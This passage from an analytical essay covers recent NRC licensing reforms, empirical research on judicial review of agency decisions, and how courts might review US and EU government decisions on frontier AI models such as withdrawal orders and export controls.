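Like Sentelle in 2016, Garcia stressed that opponents could still seek a waiver of the generic finding for an unusual plant. The margins at Diablo Canyon might be worth raising in a waiver request. But *NRC v. Texas* has made relying on a waiver riskier. Opponents whose only contention is about severe accidents need the waiver to get that contention admitted. If the commission refuses it, they can challenge the refusal in court but not the renewed licence, because they are not parties.

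## 2025 to 2026: faster licensing and the record left for a court

While the severe-accident case was before the D.C. Circuit, the commission began rewriting most of its regulations. President Trump had ordered this in Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025 to speed up reactor licensing. The new rules affect how long an application takes, which documents exist by the time a court reviews the licence, and who has tested those documents by then.

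According to the NRC, the order sets deadlines of eighteen months for decisions on some applications and one year for others. The law firm Pillsbury says a company applying to build and run a new reactor should now have a final decision within eighteen months, compared with the 25 months Congress set in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)* says the order also gave the commission nine months to propose revised rules and eighteen months to finish them. The second period ended on 23 November 2026.

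A president cannot amend the Atomic Energy Act by executive order, so the commission must still find that a plant will provide adequate protection. If its staff cannot support that finding after eighteen months, the commission cannot lawfully make it just because the deadline has arrived. A finding that looks complete is harder for a court to review. Engineers will probably check fewer alternatives in eighteen months than in three years, and a judge who reads a coherent explanation may not know which calculations they did not run.

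### Three tracks for contested hearings

The commission published its final rule on contested hearings on 3 November 2026 and applies it to proceedings noticed from 3 December. A law firm's summary in the National Law Review (2026) calls it the biggest change to the hearing rules since 2004. It sorts cases into three tracks:

| Track | Typical applications | Expected length of hearing |
|---|---|---|
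| Standard | New reactors without an approved design | About 11 to 13.5 months |
| Focused | Licence renewals, many amendments, repeat reactor designs | About 11 to 13.5 months |
| Expedited | Small power increases and some routine amendments | Under six months |

Press accounts disagree about the timing. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026), citing the American Nuclear Society's news service, gives limits of eighteen, twelve and six months for hearings. The law firm's summary, which cites the Federal Register page by page, treats eighteen and twelve months as the usual schedules for reviewing the application, and only six months as a limit on a hearing. That reading fits a remark by the commission's general counsel, Matt Pociask, that the hearing would end no later than the staff's technical review. An eighteen-month hearing could hardly end by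 then if the review also took eighteen months, because opponents first have to file contentions and a board has to admit them.

The commission dropped two proposals after taking comments. One would have restricted representation by people who are not lawyers, and the other would have made participants argue the merits of a contention before the board decided whether to admit it. Both would have been hard on small local groups, which after *NRC v. Texas* must get a contention admitted to challenge the licence in court. The basic test for admitting a contention has not changed, but opponents must now name the legal requirement they rely on and say whether the application omits something or deals with it inadequately.

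### Hearings before the staff has finished

Hearings used to begin only after the commission's staff had finished its technical review. They will now begin as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention, which Pociask thought could be within weeks. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), relaying the commission's announcement, says this should save months because the hearing and the review will run at the same time.

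It also means that witnesses may have to testify about a safety evaluation that the staff has not written. Suppose opponents argue that a reactor's emergency pump is too small. The board hears the evidence in the eighth month and rules for the applicant in the twelfth. In the fifteenth month the staff publishes its evaluation, which reveals a weakness in the pump's power supply that nobody had raised. After the "Standard Hearing Completion Date" that each hearing notice will include, a contention on a new issue must meet the commission's standards for reopening a closed record, which normally require a significant issue and evidence likely to change the result. If the commission refuses to reopen, the court reviews the refusal and may never consider the weakness in the power supply.

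The D.C. Circuit has dealt with versions of this problem before. In 1984, the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged a rule that kept the results of emergency exercises out of licensing hearings. The court held that section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act entitles opponents to a hearing on any issue material to the licence, and that a chance to ask for reopening was not a substitute. In 1990 it upheld strict rules on late contentions, even though opponents had to file before the staff's main documents appeared. But it left room for a challenge if the rules shut out a material issue that nobody could have raised earlier. The 2026 rule will therefore probably survive a challenge to its general terms, but the commission would be more likely to lose a case like the one about the pump.

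### The hearing file and the 2004 precedent

The rule also abolishes the staff's hearing file, which contained the application, the staff's main reports and its relevant correspondence with the applicant. Participants no longer have to disclose nonpublic drafts and certain internal communications, though according to the National Law Review summary, leaving these out was already common.

The documents still exist, and the commission publishes most applications and final staff evaluations. If someone sues, it must give the court the record of its decision. Opponents are disadvantaged earlier, while preparing their case, because a group that never learns that the staff questioned a calculation cannot ask a witness about it. The court then receives a record in which nobody disputed the calculation, much as Garcia's court accepted the hundredfold safety margin in *Beyond Nuclear* because the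 challengers had not contested it. A diligent group may find the correspondence in the commission's public document system, but it has to know what to look for.

The closest precedent is *Citizens Awareness Network v. United States*, which the First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, decided in December 2004. Earlier that year, the NRC had removed discovery from most hearings and left most of the questioning of witnesses to the board. It justified the new rules in *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) as making hearings "more effective and efficient". Citizen groups argued that the rules provided less than the APA requires for a hearing on the record.

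Judge Selya upheld the rules because he thought the new procedures met the APA's requirements for formal hearings. He therefore did not need to decide whether the Atomic Energy Act requires such hearings. The APA gives no general right to discovery, and the commission still made each side disclose relevant documents. The APA does allow whatever cross-examination is needed for "a full and true disclosure of the facts". The commission's lawyers assured the court that boards would permit cross-examination where necessary. Selya accepted this but warned that if the commission's practice contradicted its assurances, "nothing in this opinion will inoculate the rules against future challenges".

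*Vermont Yankee* prevents a court from restoring the hearing file merely because it was useful, and no provision of the APA requires one. But Selya relied partly on the remaining disclosure when he accepted the end of discovery, and he said the rules might already be close to the limit of what the APA permits. Opponents can now argue that the commission has also cut back the disclosure that replaced discovery. The commission has the better argument on the text, since some disclosure remains. Opponents would have a stronger case if they could show that a particular missing document would have changed the outcome of a hearing, and the rule on prejudicial error would probably require them to show this.

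### What the commission owes when it changes its mind

An agency may reverse a policy, but it must say it is doing so. The leading case is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). For years the Federal Communications Commission had not punished broadcasters for a single, passing swear word. In 2004 it decided that even one could be indecent, then applied the stricter policy to remarks by Cher and Nicole Richie at awards shows. A lower court thought the Commission had not justified the change.

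The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Scalia held that an agency must show awareness that it is changing its position and give good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove that these are better than its reasons for the old one. The opinion also set the rule, repeated in *Perez*, that some changes need a fuller explanation, such as those that contradict the agency's earlier findings. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the agency should explain why it had changed its policy, which is harder than explaining why the new one is reasonable.

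The hearing rule should pass Scalia's test without much trouble. The commission announced the change openly and said that hearings had often taken years and Congress wanted faster decisions. The commission took up the subject because of the executive order, but the order doesn't address whether an earlier hearing will find as many errors as a later one. If the commission once found that hearings work better when the parties have the staff's finished evaluation, *Fox* would require it to explain why it now thinks otherwise, or why speed is worth the loss.

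A change to a safety judgment would need more justification. If the commission had found that a certain type of reactor needs two independent cooling systems and then licensed a reactor of that type with only one, it could not explain why one is now enough by citing an eighteen-month deadline. It would have to point to new evidence, a different design or a mistake in its earlier analysis.

### Test data from other departments

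The executive order also directed the commission to create a faster route for reactor designs already tested by the Energy Department or the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. According to Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom*, the commission published the resulting rule on 26 October 2026, and it took effect on 25 November. A company can now use analyses and test results from a government demonstration reactor to support a commercial application. The company must identify any differences between the two reactors in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

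Under the proposed version of the rule, the commission would have focused on the new risks of commercial use rather than revisit safety determinations the departments had already made, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs*. The sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that commenters warned that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, that the departments might accept different levels of risk, and that some of the data might be classified.

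In response, the commission added a subsection confirming that its safety standards were unchanged. It also wrote that nothing in the rule "allows the NRC to forego an independent review". That statement helps the commission defend the rule, but a court reviewing a licence will want to see the independent review itself.

Congress gave the adequate-protection finding to the commission, so the commission cannot pass it to another department. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit said that an agency may obtain facts and advice from outsiders but must make the decision itself. The FCC had let state regulators make decisions about telephone competition that Congress had assigned to the FCC. Judge Wright had reached a similar result in *Calvert Cliffs*, when he refused to let AEC boards treat another agency's certificate as conclusive.

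Suppose a demonstration reactor ran for two years in the Idaho desert with its fuel at 900°C, and a company wants to build a commercial version that runs at 950°C near a town. If the commission wrote only that the Energy Department had found the design safe, a court should reject the commission's finding, because the department's judgment of acceptable risk depends on the standard it applied. The commission would need to identify the measurements it relied on, say why it trusted them and connect them to its own requirements. It would also have to explain why the results still hold at the higher temperature, and separately consider what an accident would do to the town. It would not need to repeat the tests, because a measured temperature is the same whichever department records it.

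The commission has taken steps that could help. Camacho (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* that commission staff may observe the departments' safety reviews, ask questions and offer comments. Staff who watched a test will understand its limits better than someone who only reads the results, but a court will see what they learned only if they put it in the licensing record. In November the commission also issued voluntary guidance, which The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) describes as a roadmap to the requirements for such applications. An applicant who follows it carefully should supply much of the connection required for the finding.

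Classified data would raise the same difficulty as the secret attack study at Diablo Canyon, which the judges had to read without an independent expert.

### Fewer outside reviews in the record

Some reactor applications need a hearing even if nobody objects. The commission traditionally held these mandatory hearings after the staff had finished its review, to confirm that the review was adequate. The commission says it will now hold them early in the review, when public input can be most informative (Exchange Monitor, 2026). It also removed regulations that required specific environmental findings in these cases. Its reason, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), is that mandatory hearings do not call for specific detailed findings.

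Those findings dated back to *Calvert Cliffs*, which applied even to unopposed plants. An early hearing cannot test an evaluation that the staff has not yet written, so the staff's documents may become the only explanation of an unopposed licence. This will have limited effect in court because, if nobody intervened, the applicant is the only party under *NRC v. Texas*, and a successful applicant has no reason to sue. Members of Congress and the public are the most likely to miss the written findings, which they could read without going to court.

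The commission is also narrowing the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel whose letter was disputed in the Midland case. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule published on 17 November. The rule keeps the reviews that the commission believes the statute requires, but the commission would no longer have to send the committee licence renewal applications. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the commission receives significant adverse comments by 17 December.

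The committee must still publish its reports on new reactors. For a renewal, however, the committee's letter was an expert assessment by people who worked for neither the applicant nor the commission's staff. The letter helped the commission in court if it was favourable, and raised objections for the commission to answer if it was critical. Losing this assessment may matter most for ageing equipment. In *Beyond Nuclear*, the commission relied partly on owners' programmes for managing worn parts, which the committee previously reviewed when a plant applied for renewal.

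The rule would also end the committee's power to recommend a new regulation and receive a response within ninety days, so outside experts would lose a way to make the commission explain why it had not acted. The commission could still ask the committee for a particular review.

The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, says in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) that the change "focuses that expertise where it matters most". The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also supports the change. Nieh's argument is fair for routine renewals of well-understood plants, but less convincing where operators want to run a plant for eighty years, since no plant has yet run that long.

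The commission chose a direct final rule, a faster procedure for changes that an agency expects to draw no serious opposition. That expectation seems optimistic for a change affecting a committee that Congress made independent after the dispute over Fermi 1. The commission had earlier used the same procedure to phase out its requirement that designers consider aircraft impacts. After critics objected, it withdrew that part and reissued it with answers to their comments. This took several months, but it gave a court much more of the commission's reasoning to review.

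The environmental record is shrinking too. Since 29 April 2026, the commission has exempted more kinds of routine decision from individual environmental assessments, according to National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*. The newly exempt decisions include certificates for spent fuel casks and some changes to fire protection, emergency planning and security. The commission concluded from its past reviews that such decisions do not significantly affect the environment. A court can review that general reasoning and consider whether a particular case is unusual, but it will not have a separate environmental assessment of that case.

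The commission may also make broader changes to its environmental rules. In July 2025 it told its staff to propose new rules and to consider the effect of *Seven County*. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Moves Forward With NEPA Overhaul*, the staff was to consider exempting second licence renewals and microreactors, and to let applicants prepare environmental documents under the commission's oversight. The commission can support an exemption for cask certificates with decades of similar decisions, but it has far less experience with microreactors. Sentelle's 2012 ruling on leaking fuel pools shows that even a good record may not be enough if the commission has not explained why the future will resemble the past.

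### Unchanged standards and a smaller staff

The commission maintains that none of this weakens its scrutiny. Applicants must meet the same safety requirements, and its staff must still evaluate each plant independently. Commissioner Bradley Crowell was less confident about the staff at a Senate committee hearing in May 2026. "The people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks," he said, adding that interns and fellows would replace them. FedScoop reports that senators also raised the possibility of "skipped steps". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts in the 2027 budget.

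The people applying a legal standard can become less able to do so even when the standard stays the same. Courts are poorly placed to detect this because they normally presume that officials did their work properly, and they do not ask how many experienced engineers read an application. An opponent would need to find a resulting flaw in the document itself, such as a missing estimate or an unanswered comment. *Baltimore Gas* adds to the difficulty because judges defer to the commission's expertise as an institution without asking whether it still has those experts.

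The commission also has a practical reason to maintain the quality of its explanations. Cutting the deadline for a new reactor from 25 months to 18 saves seven months, while the licensing halt after the 2012 waste ruling lasted more than two years. A court might be more reluctant to vacate a license after *Seven County*, but that decision concerned environmental studies, and a serious gap in a safety finding could still delay a reactor by far longer than the new schedule saves.

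Opponents have sixty days under the Hobbs Act to challenge the new rules directly. Counted from publication, the deadline is late December 2026 for the test-data rule and early January 2027 for the hearing rule. Opponents who prefer to challenge the rules through a case in which they caused visible harm will have to wait longer, because even an expedited hearing noticed in December 2026 could run until the middle of 2027.

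## What studies show about judicial review and written reasons

Researchers have studied judicial review and written reasons by counting who wins in court, following cases after a remand, and timing how long agencies take to write rules. In laboratory experiments, they have also asked volunteers and judges to explain their decisions. Nobody has randomly chosen which agency decisions opponents could challenge in court. Few researchers looked at nuclear licensing, and most of the evidence comes from the EPA, the Interior Department and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

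### How often agencies win

Agencies win most of their cases in the courts of appeals. In the best-known count, published in 1990, Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found that courts upheld agencies in 55 per cent of cases in 1965, 61 per cent in 1975, 81 per cent in 1985 and 76 per cent in 1988. Of the years they studied, the rate was highest in 1985, a year after *Chevron*, so the new doctrine seemed to have helped agencies. In *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, Barnett and Walker (2017) studied 1,558 agency interpretations that appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. The courts upheld 71 per cent of them, and the rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher when judges applied *Chevron* than when they did not.

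The doctrine may not have caused that gap, because judges had some choice about when to apply it. A judge who already agreed with the agency could cite *Chevron*, and one who disagreed could find the statute clear. Stiglitz (2026) addressed this problem in *Deference Realities* by comparing results over time. He trained language models on cases that legal experts had labelled, then used them to sort about 500,000 published federal decisions going back to 1875. On average, agencies won 58 per cent of the disputes about their reading of a statute in the courts of appeals and 50 per cent in the Supreme Court.

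Stiglitz compared agencies' success before and after the 1984 *Chevron* decision, using periods of five to forty years and allowing for changes in the judges and agencies involved. To judge whether a change was large enough to matter, he compared it with the average difference in agencies' success between two randomly chosen appeals courts, about 5 percentage points. For the courts of appeals, all but one of his estimates of *Chevron*'s effect were reliably smaller than that. He suggests that busy judges defer in routine cases whatever the doctrine, and that in the few cases they care about, any doctrine is flexible enough for them to reach the result they want.

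His averages are well below the success rates that Schuck and Elliott found for the 1980s, probably because the studies counted different kinds of cases. He studied disputes about what statutes mean, while most challenges to the NRC concern its evidence and explanations. Even so, his results are a reason to doubt that *Loper Bright* will change outcomes as much as many lawyers expect.

A comparable count for the NRC is hard to find. Its famous cases are a poor substitute, since a routine victory rarely becomes famous.

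### What happens after a remand

Schuck and Elliott also followed up cases that courts had sent back to agencies and found that challengers eventually obtained a major change in the agency's position in about 40 per cent of them. William Jordan studied remands in a 2000 article. According to Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, he traced every rule that the D.C. Circuit remanded between 1985 and 1995 and found only five cases out of 61 in which the agency recovered none of what it had wanted. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, puts his sample at 71 cases.

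These results are compatible because an agency can keep most of a policy and still make a major change to it, as the NRC did when it rewrote its backfit rule. Schuck and Elliott would count that as a gain for the challengers, while Jordan would count it as a recovery by the agency.

Neither study examined whether the agency's second decision was better than its first. A major change may correct an error, or it may remove a useful requirement that the agency no longer wants to defend. If the decision stays the same, it may have been right the first time, or the agency may have written a better justification for a mistake.

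### Judges' politics

Hard-look review would be less attractive if judges looked harder at decisions they disliked. In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, Miles and Sunstein (2008) tested for this in published appeals-court rulings from 1996 to 2006 on decisions by the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board. They classed an agency decision as liberal if a company had challenged it, and as conservative if a union or an environmental group had. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were considerably more likely to strike down conservative decisions than liberal ones, and the reverse was true of Republican appointees.

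Sunstein and Miles (2009), in *Depoliticizing Administrative Law*, report that voting was most political when presidents of one party had appointed all three judges on a panel. They thought the results raised "grave doubts" about hard-look review as a neutral safeguard and perhaps justified softening it, though they did not conclude that politics dominates judges' votes.

Peter Strauss, a law professor who had been the NRC's first general counsel, replied that they might be blaming *State Farm* for something inevitable. Judges had political views before 1983 and would keep them under any other test. The objection is fair, because the study compared judges with one another, not legal standards. A vaguer test requiring only that a decision be "rational" might leave even more room for politics. Agencies also lose for reasons other than political disagreement. Wiseman and Wright (2020) argue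 that courts regularly block agencies even when the agencies are doing what Congress and the president want.

How far the pattern extends to reactors is uncertain. A nuclear licence is harder to label as liberal or conservative than a pollution limit, particularly now that many people in both parties support nuclear power. The D.C. Circuit panel that upheld the NRC's waste study in 2016 was unanimous, although Presidents Carter, Reagan and George W. Bush had each appointed one of its judges. One case proves little, and Sunstein and Miles would expect politics to matter less on a mixed panel like this one.

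### Does review slow rulemaking?

In 1992 Thomas McGarity argued that federal rulemaking had become "ossified", a term he credited to Elliott. Agencies knew that a court might overturn a rule because of one unanswered comment or weak study, so they spent years protecting every part of it. Some rules took so long that agencies gave up on them or looked for less formal ways to regulate. McGarity also blamed Congress and the White House for requiring more and more analysis, but he and his supporters blamed the courts most.

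The most detailed evidence concerns the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the agency that lost *State Farm*. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst described how the agency began by writing many standards for new cars, then largely turned to recalls in the mid-1970s. Courts had blocked several important standards but usually upheld recalls. A standard can make every new car safer, whereas a recall only repairs a defect in cars already sold. McGarity and Wagner, in *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling*, quote the book's conclusion that judges' demands had led to "a general suppression of the use of rules".

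Congress also blocked the agency. In 1974 it cancelled the agency's requirement that a car should not start until the front passengers had fastened their belts, which drivers hated. Some of the judges' interventions may have been right. In 1978 the Ninth Circuit suspended part of a standard for truck brakes after evidence that the new anti-lock systems were unreliable and could make trucks more dangerous. A history that counts abandoned rules would treat that ruling as a harm caused by judicial review. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) argues more generally that individual case studies cannot establish what caused a delay.

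Yackee and Yackee collected every rule that the Interior Department proposed for public comment from 1950 to 1990, including rules on national parks, grazing, mining and endangered species. They found 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules, and compared the years up to 1975 with the years after.

| | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed rules that took about 200 days or less from proposal | 80% | 40% |
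| Completed rules that took a year or less | 90% | 65% |
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Average length of a National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The department took longer to make rules, but the number it issued each year rose by more than half, and it abandoned proposals no more often than before. Yackee and Yackee called the evidence of ossification mixed and relatively weak. McGarity had complained of rules that took five years, but only seventeen of the rules they studied took that long.

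They also found a possible benefit in the longer documents. In 1959 the Park Service could finish a rule by saying that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", without mentioning what anyone had said. In 1986, when it limited signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House, it answered the comments in nearly 6,000 words. Length is only a rough measure of quality, but a reader of the 1959 rule could not have known whether the Park Service had considered any objections.

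Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, was not persuaded by the test. He admitted that he was not neutral, having long accepted McGarity's thesis, but he identified weaknesses. Supporters of the thesis were worried about roughly a hundred very costly or controversial rules a year, and most of the Interior Department's rules were neither. He also objected to 1975 as the dividing line, because courts had been demanding elaborate hearings before then, and the Supreme Court ended this practice in 1973 and in *Vermont Yankee*.

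Pierce's best objection is that counting from the published proposal leaves out much of an agency's work. Agencies do much of it beforehand, partly because courts may reject a final rule that differs too much from the proposal. Wendy Wagner and two colleagues had studied ninety EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that the average rule took four years before the proposal and another year and a half after it. Pierce applied that ratio to the Interior Department and estimated that most of its rules took six to eight years in total. That estimate is too high. A rule on duck hunting is unlikely to need as much preparation as one on toxic emissions. Pierce also applied the ratio to a period of two years, by which time about 90 per cent of the department's later rules were finished, so even on his own ratio a typical rule would have taken much less.

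Pierce did not use the Interior Department's figures, but they give his argument some support. After 1973, the department's Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year, but slightly under 60 per cent of its rules on endangered species. The slower rules involved disputed science and angry opponents, and rules about reactors have more in common with them than with rules about hunting seasons. However, the comparison cannot separate the effect of courts from the difficulty of the subject.

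Other studies have found little sign of ossification, but they do not isolate the effect of the courts either. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints might even speed rules up. The constraints tested included White House review and required studies of small businesses, and the finding may reflect agencies working harder on important rules. Connor Raso examined whether five agencies were replacing rules with informal guidance from 1996 to 2006. They issued an average of only 0.08 significant guidance documents for each binding rule, though he relied on the lists that agencies put on their own websites. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and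 reported that the agencies issue numerous rules. Officials may not know, or want to admit, which rules their agencies never attempted.

There is good evidence that agencies took longer to make rules and wrote longer explanations for them after the mid-1970s, but only weak evidence that courts stopped agencies from making most kinds of rule. Pierce himself said that nobody had systematically measured how long the most important rules take from start to finish.

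### Challenges to agency models

Nuclear safety findings depend heavily on models, and so do many EPA rules. An EPA model might use a river's flow, temperature and nitrogen content to estimate how much algae will grow, and then predict whether fish will die. Opponents can challenge the assumptions in each step. McGarity and Wagner reviewed thirty years of such challenges and found that courts accept simplified models and incomplete data, so long as the agency explained its choices at the time.

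Courts can strike down an agency's decision when it relies on a general model that does not fit the case. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the EPA had used a standard model of how gases spread to classify an industrial chemical as a high-risk air pollutant, although the chemical is solid at ordinary temperatures. A judge can see that mismatch without knowing much about dispersion equations. The D.C. Circuit struck down the classification because the EPA could not show a rational connection between the model and the way the substance behaves.

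This is encouraging evidence of what non-experts can do, but it doesn't cover the errors they miss. McGarity and Wagner studied court decisions, so a flaw that no challenger found would not appear in their study. The NRC's comparison of severe-accident risks may be an example, because neither side in *Beyond Nuclear* questioned the hundredfold margin. McGarity and Wagner also left out economic models and most agencies other than the EPA, and they drew lessons from cases without measuring how often courts got the science right.

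### Experiments on giving reasons

Psychologists have tested more directly whether people think better when they expect to justify themselves. In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments and concluded that the effect depends on the kind of accountability. People were most likely to think carefully and question their own views if they learned, before making up their minds, that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they did not know. It also helped if the audience cared about accuracy and about how the decision was reached.

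In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, participants read the evidence in a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Most gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this mistake, but those who learned it only after reading the evidence did not. Other studies found that people who had already committed to a position used the time to defend it, and that people who knew what their audience wanted tended to agree with the audience.

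A demand for reasons can also make judgment worse. In a 1989 experiment, Tetlock and Richard Boettger gave people some useful information about a student, mixed with irrelevant details, and asked them to predict the student's grades. Participants who expected to justify their predictions paid more attention to both the useful information and the irrelevant details. Justice Black had similarly warned in *Chenery* that agencies might sink into minutiae.

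By these standards, an NRC engineer who starts a review knowing that unknown judges may later examine the reasoning is in a fairly good position, unlike an official who drafts a justification after the commissioners have decided. The contemporaneous-reasons rule applies equally to both, since it requires only that the agency give its reasons by the time it acts. The research also offers an argument for the NRC's new practice of starting hearings early, because staff would face questions before committing themselves. But an official who knows that the White House wants a licence within eighteen months also has an audience whose wishes are clear.

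Most of these experiments tested individuals, often students, on short tasks with little at stake. Later work with real judges gives more reason for caution. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 32 US federal judges just under an hour to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case, and varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy, and none mentioned the defendant's character.

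Spamann and a larger group repeated the experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, including China and the United States, in a study published in 2021. The effect of precedent was again barely detectable. The first study had a very small sample, and neither study compared judges who wrote reasons with judges who did not. But the results suggest that written reasons can be sincere and lawful in form while leaving out what influenced the decision.

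That is a serious problem if the purpose of reasons is to reveal an official's motives. It matters less for a claim that others can check. If the NRC writes that a pump delivers enough water to cool the core, an engineer can test the calculation regardless of what the commissioners privately thought.

### Unlitigated decisions and avoided accidents

Almost all studies of courts begin with cases that somebody chose to bring. If opponents challenge only the ten weakest of an agency's hundred decisions and the agency loses five, its success rate in court is 50 per cent, though at least 95 of its decisions stood. The agency may still lose half its cases after becoming more careful if opponents again pick the closest ones.

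Stiglitz thinks selection is a smaller problem for federal rules than for private disputes. Agencies issue only about 75 major rules a year, each affects people who can afford a lawsuit, and he cites an EPA audit which found that 80 per cent of that agency's rules ended up in court. But Cary Coglianese checked court records in the 1990s and found challenges to only about a quarter of EPA rules. Stiglitz allows for the uncertainty by calculating the results if agencies had won every missing case and if they had lost every one. Selection is probably a greater problem for reactor licences because, after *NRC v. Texas*, a case about a licence depends on whether an opponent had the money and expertise to get a contention admitted.

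A count of wins and remands in court records also leaves out decisions that agencies changed because they feared a lawsuit. The NRC's staff might repair a weak analysis before publishing it, which would be a benefit of judicial review, or they might drop a useful safety requirement because it would be hard to defend, which would be a harm.

None of these studies measures accidents avoided. The closest evidence is a historical example that Pierce takes from Mashaw. In 1852 Congress set up a board to prevent steamboat explosions. The board had to state reasons for its actions, but no court could review them, and within five years explosions had fallen by 80 per cent. Pierce offers this as evidence of how well an agency can work without judges. It could equally show that written reasons are useful even without court review, or that neither reasons nor courts mattered much, because Congress had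 also given the board power over boilers and the people who ran them.

Steamboats exploded often enough for people to notice the change, but serious reactor accidents are much rarer. If each US reactor had a one in 10,000 chance of serious core damage every year, the 94 now running would together have about one such accident a century. Even if judicial review halved that risk, it would take several centuries of accident records to detect the reduction.

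## 2023 to 2026: which government decisions on frontier AI a court can review

No US law requires a federal agency to find a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, safe before its developer releases it. A court therefore has nothing like a reactor licence to review. Governments have made other decisions about these models, and in 2026 US courts ruled on some of them. For a court to review such a decision as it would a nuclear licence, an official must have decided something binding, under a legal standard, and given reasons that judges can examine. The main instruments compare as follows:

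| Instrument | Binding decision by an official? | Standard | Reasons a court can examine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | None in law | No |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No approval of models | Duties to disclose, register or undergo audits | None on whether a model is safe |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Only on whether the developer took part | Participation in testing | Perhaps, on participation |
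| Export controls on Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes | National security | Probably not |
| Pentagon designations of Anthropic, March 2026 | Yes | "Supply chain risk" | Yes |
| EU restriction or withdrawal of a model | Yes | "Necessary and appropriate" | Yes |

### The European Commission's power over models

The European Union has come closest to a safety decision that a court could review. Its AI Act of 2024 lets developers release a general-purpose model without asking permission, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce their duties under the Act. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents do not show whether it complies, or to investigate a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under Article 93 the Commission can then tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw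 or recall the model.

The Commission can tell a developer to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The Act does not repeat those words for withdrawing a model, which the Commission may require where "necessary and appropriate". A developer would argue, probably rightly, that the Commission can't order a withdrawal on weaker evidence than it needs to order a safeguard, because EU law also requires such measures to be proportionate. The Commission would therefore have to explain why a safeguard was not enough.

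Article 93 describes all these measures as requests, and the EU courts normally review only acts with binding legal effects. But if a developer ignores a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A court would probably treat a request backed by a fine of that size as binding.

The developer's right to be heard comes from the EU's rules on unsafe products, which the AI Act applies to these models. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before adopting it. In an emergency, it can act first and hear the developer promptly afterwards. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also requires legal acts to "state the reasons on which they are based". The US Administrative Procedure Act has no equally general rule.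 After the Commission's decision, the developer has two months to challenge it in the EU's General Court, and can appeal that court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The decision normally stays in force in the meantime.

EU judges may look more closely at an agency's expertise than US judges do. In 1991 the Court of Justice reviewed a refusal to let the Technical University of Munich import a Japanese electron microscope free of duty. The Commission had relied on a group of experts who thought a European microscope would do just as well. The Court held that the Commission must examine all relevant facts carefully and impartially, hear the importer and give adequate reasons. It also found that the experts lacked the technical knowledge the question required. A US court applying *Baltimore Gas* would be unlikely to ask whether the NRC's staff had the technical knowledge they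 needed.

The Commission's powers over AI models were four months old in December 2026, too new for the EU courts to have settled how fully it must explain its decisions. Developers are also better protected than people who fear a model. A developer can challenge an order to withdraw its model, but people who think the Commission should have ordered a withdrawal have no approval decision to challenge, and EU law gives them very little scope to sue over its failure to act. They are in much the same position as Americans whose petitions the NRC has refused since *Heckler v. Chaney*.

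### Promises, disclosure laws and a bill

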